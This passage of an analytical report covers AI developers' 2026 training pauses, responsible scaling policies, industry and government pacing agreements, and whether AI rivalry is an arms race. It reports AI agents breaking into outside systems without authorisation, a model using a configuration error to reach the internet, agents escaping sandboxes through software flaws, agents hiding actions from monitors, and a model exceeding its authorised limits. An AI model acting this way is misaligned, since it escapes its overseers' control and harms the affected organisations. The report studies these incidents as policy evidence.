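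Later revisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the three commitments. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, added that Anthropic might also pause in other circumstances, which the company described as mostly a clarification. By version 3.4, of 8 July, Anthropic had promised to "strongly consider" such a pause, though the decision is still its own. In version 3.4, the research threshold also excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress is steady or slowing, so the promises to delay will probably take effect later.

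*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, described a "rather negative" first reaction to the revised policy but noted that Anthropic was not weakening any safeguard already in place. Anthropic turned its commitment to a demanding standard of security against theft into a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, it added a list of non-binding safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

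In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments altogether and would now release a model whenever its own arguments satisfied it. He still thought it more honest to drop a promise openly than to break it quietly just before a launch. That seems fair, but outsiders now have less to hold the company to, because it is harder to check whether Anthropic has weighed benefits against risks in good faith than whether it has paused at a threshold.

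### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. Both companies then held back some of their work.

OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It then continued with smaller-scale work but kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slower pace to a break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cyber security.

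OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in, so its case is a cleaner test of the written promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company announced it would slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that this restraint would survive commercial pressure.

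The first customers got Astra 27 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run yet, and released it first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed. The company also restricted the model's cyber functions, so the framework affected what most customers could do with Astra as well as when they got it.

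Anthropic at first said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing all training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October after fixing the flaws the agents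 found.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Customers got a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

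The next table lists the five restraints. Each company acted alone in every case, with no agreement that a rival would do the same.

| Restraint | How long it lasted | Rival releases around that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some frontier training | 2 weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| OpenAI slows work on GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from announcement to first release | Grok 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
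| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | GPT-6 Astra, three days after Anthropic disclosed the pause |
| OpenAI pauses all training of its most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September, limited access) |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor came out in November | Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek's October revision of V4.1-Flash |

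Rivals kept releasing models throughout, but this doesn't show that they sped up to exploit a pause. A company that launches a model in late September has been working on it for months and would probably have launched it anyway. Rivals can respond to a pause only if it lasts long enough for them to change their plans. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, much less than the four to seven months that AISI thought the best open-weight models were behind closed ones in cyber work.

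No public data shows that OpenAI or Anthropic lost sales because of these decisions. A late launch must have cost OpenAI something if customers were waiting for GPT-6.1, but many could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

The clearest known loss comes from the safeguards that followed the pauses. OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to everything the company runs, its chips would need twelve months to do ten months' work, a loss of two months every year. That is more than twice as long as both training pauses together. The overhead probably applies to only part of the computing, but even half that loss would be longer than the pauses.

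OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes more permanent restrictions. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. Frontier training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI says its stricter requirements slow its releases. These rules have no end date, so they could eventually hold the company back more than any of the pauses did, unless it relaxes them when a rival pulls ahead.

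### Agreements between rivals

Alongside these separate decisions, the companies began to talk about slowing down together. Axios reported that by 19 August the frontier developers had all adopted the word "pacing" and joined in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Agreeing on a word doesn't require a company to slow down, and it can call almost any schedule "paced" if nobody has defined how fast is too fast.

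On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

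That exchange is the best evidence of reciprocity from these months, because one company made a promise and its main rival then made the same one. The promise is also the least demanding of the three steps. Evaluators may find problems that delay a model, but their presence doesn't by itself slow training. Neither company promised to limit its speed unilaterally.

Evaluators could still make it easier for developers to hold back later by revealing sooner that a rival has sped up, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. This works only if evaluators are allowed to tell other companies, or at least a regulator, what they have seen.

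The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it and committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

Its audits might matter more through their effect on the clauses that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every close competitor is being careful, and an outside audit is one of the few things that could provide that evidence. The same audits could help OpenAI justify lowering its safeguards, because confirming that a rival's are poor would meet the first requirement for doing so. No Chinese developer signed, so if DeepSeek or another Chinese company came close to building a highly capable model, Anthropic would need evidence about it from another source.

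Governments have made less progress. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments did not announce any limit on training or deployment. A warning channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but neither side can learn from it whether the other has slowed down, and the coordination models depend on each side knowing that.

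### Reasons to pause without a rival

Most of the pauses would have made sense for a company with no competitors. A developer whose agents have broken into someone else's system may have to pay for the damage and answer to prosecutors, customers and insurers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. If the same fault is likely to cause another break-in next week, stopping to repair it can be the best choice whatever rivals do.

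OpenAI's second pause fits this explanation closely. It began with a containment failure and ended once the company had tested and repaired its systems, and OpenAI didn't tie either date to anything a competitor did. Anthropic's summer pause likewise followed incidents of its own. That pause doesn't show whether Anthropic will keep its new commitments, which concern competitors and highly capable research models.

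The slowdown of Astra is stronger evidence that written promises matter, because a test result triggered it and OpenAI had said more than a year earlier what such a result would require. But OpenAI made the decision within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when launching a model with dangerous cyber skills would have looked especially reckless. Nobody can say whether it would have followed the framework as readily without the break-in.

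OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. It gave up a planned launch while Anthropic and Google were releasing new models, which a company that cared only about releasing its strongest model first would not have done. But a model that exceeds its authorised limits is also a bad product, and a bank would be unlikely to want it near its accounts. Safety and commercial interest may therefore both have been reasons not to launch. They would have conflicted if customers had wanted the model anyway, or if the danger had fallen mainly on people who weren't customers.

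A developer's pause gives organisations more time to test the model they already have. The Pentagon's 30-day clock starts only when a new model is released to the public, so the department has no need to hurry over a model that OpenAI withholds. An organisation that insists on the newest system can switch suppliers instead. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, but the Pentagon had already ruled out that option by excluding Anthropic.

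## Whether these rivalries are arms races

Amodei and Altman agreed in September 2026 that developers should pace frontier development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he is right, every pause helps a rival, but if there is no race to win, a pause may do little more than delay a launch.

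### The fear of falling behind

American politicians of both parties say that coming second is the greater danger. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Democratic senator Chuck Schumer's warning that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. Hegseth makes the same argument about the military with the phrase "speed wins".

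Executives make a similar argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that Altman and Amodei both think a more democratic world depends on democracies being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Both run companies that gain from public support for building AGI quickly, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it wrong.

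A state can also feel driven to compete without wanting to win anything. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 observation that many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure, a problem called the security dilemma. For example, a country might build AI to track its rival's mobile missile launchers purely to get early warning of an attack. The rival, seeing that the system could help destroy those launchers, might then build something similar.

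Inspectors can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are hard to count and their abilities are hard to measure. So each side may assume the worst about the other. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how an army that keeps people in charge should respond to one whose machines decide faster, even if they decide badly.

In a security dilemma, both states may prefer restraint but doubt each other, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Racing need not be the best choice whatever the other side does. The dilemma therefore gives states reason to fear falling behind, but much less reason to think reassurance is useless.

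### Military spending as a test

Scharre accepts that there is a security dilemma but rejects the label "arms race". He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which the military spending of two or more comparable nations grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Normal growth was 4–5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 20–25%. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a standard example.

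By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget of over $700 billion. For AI alone to raise the growth of a budget that size from 5% to 10%, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in one year, seven times the estimated 2020 total.

Later figures look more like a race but are still consistent with Scharre's conclusion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. But Wallace's threshold applies to the whole military budget, and $1.8 billion would have been only a quarter of 1% of the budget for 2020. (The request evidently covers less than the $5 billion estimate did, so the two figures don't form a trend.) The figures don't settle the matter for late 2026, because they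 stop in 2024 and cover only one country, while the test requires abnormal growth in both.

Spending may also be the wrong thing to measure. Scharre leaves out private investment because most of it doesn't go into weapons, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that the leading companies aren't building any. That point is weaker now than it was in 2021, because the Pentagon runs commercial models on its own networks and has used one in the Iran war. The guidance computers in Russian drones cost $249 each, so two armies can keep responding to each other's improvements without much effect on either budget.

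Scharre allows for this by using "arms race" in a looser sense borrowed from biology, where predators and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains for long. He thinks armies could get into an "arms race in speed", in which each automates more to keep up and people lose control over the fighting. Kempkey and colleagues go further, arguing that arms-race dynamics are already observable, partly because states try out AI weapons in other countries' wars and share what they learn. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many separate AI arms races instead of a single contest between the United States and China. That prediction fits this report's cases fairly well, since jamming and drone guidance in Ukraine look much more like an arms race than office software at the Pentagon does.

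Militaries can also skip tests without pressure from a rival. Developers of the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the skipped tests. A rushed AI project is therefore weak evidence of an arms race unless evidence shows that pressure from a competitor caused the rush.

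### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of a race from the risks of talking about one. They warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also saw real changes in strategy behind the rhetoric, such as companies' competition for scarce researchers.

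Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in a 2025 follow-up, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. According to Transformer, he calls the story of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else) a "dangerous fiction" because it is inaccurate but could become self-fulfilling.

The main evidence concerns China's aims. Its AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

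This evidence has gaps. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI, and a government might keep such a project secret. China's restraint may also reflect a shortage of chips, in which case it might start racing once it had enough. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer chips and less money.

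Transformer's article is not neutral, because its author wrote a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same theme. But it gives good reasons to suspect some of the people who spread the story. According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

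Arbel and Tokson explain how talk of an arms race could become true. Each government sees the other's investment as hostile and invests more, which the other takes as proof that it was right to worry. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

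That is one remark at one conference. Evidence that talk caused a race would have to include a decision that leaders would have made differently without the talk. The Pentagon's AI budget requests grew while officials were warning about China, but China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, so the requests could as easily have been a response to that goal as to the warnings.

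In the two-agency example, suppose a speech about a race lowers one agency's estimate of the chance that its rival will choose the tested model from 60% to 40%. In the stag hunt, the estimate is now below the 50% threshold, so the agency should switch to the untested model, even though its rival's plans haven't changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speech doesn't change the agency's best choice. Anyone who blames rhetoric for the race is therefore relying on something like the coordination account.

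### "Bigger is better" as a norm

A different criticism concerns what the rivals are competing over. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker argue that the preference for ever-larger models is a costly norm rather than a technical necessity. In their view, the models' demand for computing grows faster than their performance, and the norm concentrates power in the few companies that can afford such models.

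Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, applies a similar argument to countries. He thinks that for most sectors, using AI on a large scale matters far more than having a slightly better model. Kyle Chan, a China specialist quoted by Transformer, says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", including efficiency and adoption. A country that competes hard may therefore still favour small models.

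Drones and fast trading support this criticism, but negotiation and cyber security count against it because stronger models did better there. Buyers have to test a smaller model on each task to learn whether they need the larger one or are choosing it out of habit. A buyer who pays for the largest model without running that test is following the norm, even if the larger model would have done better. Some of the Chinese customers who wanted the "full-blooded" R1 seem to have bought it without testing a smaller model.

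### How long a lead lasts

The most useful disagreement between people who see these rivalries as arms races and people who don't is over a factual question, how long a lead in capability lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the best open-weight models were about four months behind.

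Arbel and Tokson attribute short leads to the way knowledge leaks between companies. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but releasing it in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose. A leader's faster progress may therefore help its rivals progress faster too.

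Leads in manufacturing last much longer. The makers of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage depends on factories and skills that competitors cannot download. A country may therefore lose its lead in models within months but keep its lead in chips, which determine how many copies of a model it can run at once.

oiip's *The Great AI Game*, a paper from an Austrian foreign policy institute, calls the rapid catch-up of open models the main reason that smaller powers still have access to AI near the frontier. It expects the future to depend on whether leading companies can stop others from copying their models cheaply.

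The believers' best reply is that leads will no longer be short once AI can do AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever automates research first will improve faster than everyone else and turn the resulting lead into military power. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

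A lead of a few months could come to matter more if capability grows faster. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a rival four months behind has 79% of the leader's capability. If capability doubles every four months, the rival has half, and if it doubles every month, one sixteenth. In all three cases the rival reaches the leader's present level in four months, provided that it follows the same path and nobody stops it, but with faster growth the leader can do far more in the meantime.

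Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will accelerate this much, because returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would limit growth. But even Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, finds it plausible that AI could at some point make a lead permanent. According to an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, the advantage would have to be decisive at once, because Chinese labs would probably follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

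In an early pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. There was no sign of this by June 2026, when the lead was still changing hands every few weeks. The later cycles have hardly begun, however, so the prediction could still come true.

### Two readings of a short lead

These figures describe developers. An army or a bank that buys a model gains a lead over its rivals only if they can't buy the same one or are slower to adopt it. Two banks can switch to a new model on the same afternoon, regardless of the competition among developers.

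A seven-week lead can lead such a buyer to upgrade constantly, because a model from a few months ago is no longer the best. It can also be a reason not to hurry, since whatever the buyer misses today will soon be available from several suppliers, possibly as an open-weight model.

Suppose an organisation picks the best model available, tests it for *T* weeks and then uses it for *R* weeks before replacing it. The model is *T* weeks behind the frontier on its first day of use and *T* + *R* weeks behind on its last, so the average lag is *T* + *R*/2 weeks.

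| Testing | Time between upgrades | Average time behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 13 weeks | 18.5 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 52 weeks | 28 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 52 weeks | 38 weeks |

An organisation in the last row gains 10 weeks by cutting its testing from 12 weeks to two. It gains 19.5 weeks by keeping the full 12 weeks of testing but upgrading every quarter. Someone worried about falling behind should therefore consider more frequent upgrades before shorter tests, although testing four times a year costs more than testing once.

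Constant upgrading makes sense if being a few weeks behind can cause irreversible harm, as when a criminal finds a flaw before the bank does. The new model also has to improve on the user's own task enough to outweigh any faults it may introduce. A change of leader doesn't establish this, since the new leader may be ahead by a trivial margin or on skills the user doesn't need.

Waiting does little harm if the user can collect most of the missed benefit later and no rival can do something irreversible in the meantime. A hospital that adopts a better model for drafting records three months late loses only the time the model would have saved in those months. This reasoning also assumes that leads stay short. If automated research made a lead permanent, an organisation that had relied on catching up might no longer be able to buy the best model.

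### How experts rate the pressure

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks of AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%, with a margin of 12.0% to 21.6%. Because either outcome would count as a catastrophe, the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death alone.

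In a second scenario, with practical countermeasures in place, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. All 24 stayed above 5%, so the experts' average for competition must have fallen to between 5% and 10%. They evidently think countermeasures can reduce the risk, which fits poorly with the view that rivals will race whatever anyone does.

The ratings are good evidence that many specialists take competitive pressure seriously, but much weaker evidence of how often it leads to disaster, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The margin of error describes the panel's average, so it would shrink with a larger panel even if all the experts were wrong. The experts also read one another's answers, and several, including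 Manheim, Cave and Han, have written about races or similar failures, so their agreement does not independently confirm that literature.

The question also limits what the answers can show. It described AI developers or "state-like actors" competing in a "race" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. An army could fit that description, but a hospital or a bank would not. The experts rated how bad such a race would be, and nobody asked them whether "race" was the right word. An expert who thinks the race is mostly talk could still have given it a high score, because talk alone may make a company release a model too early.
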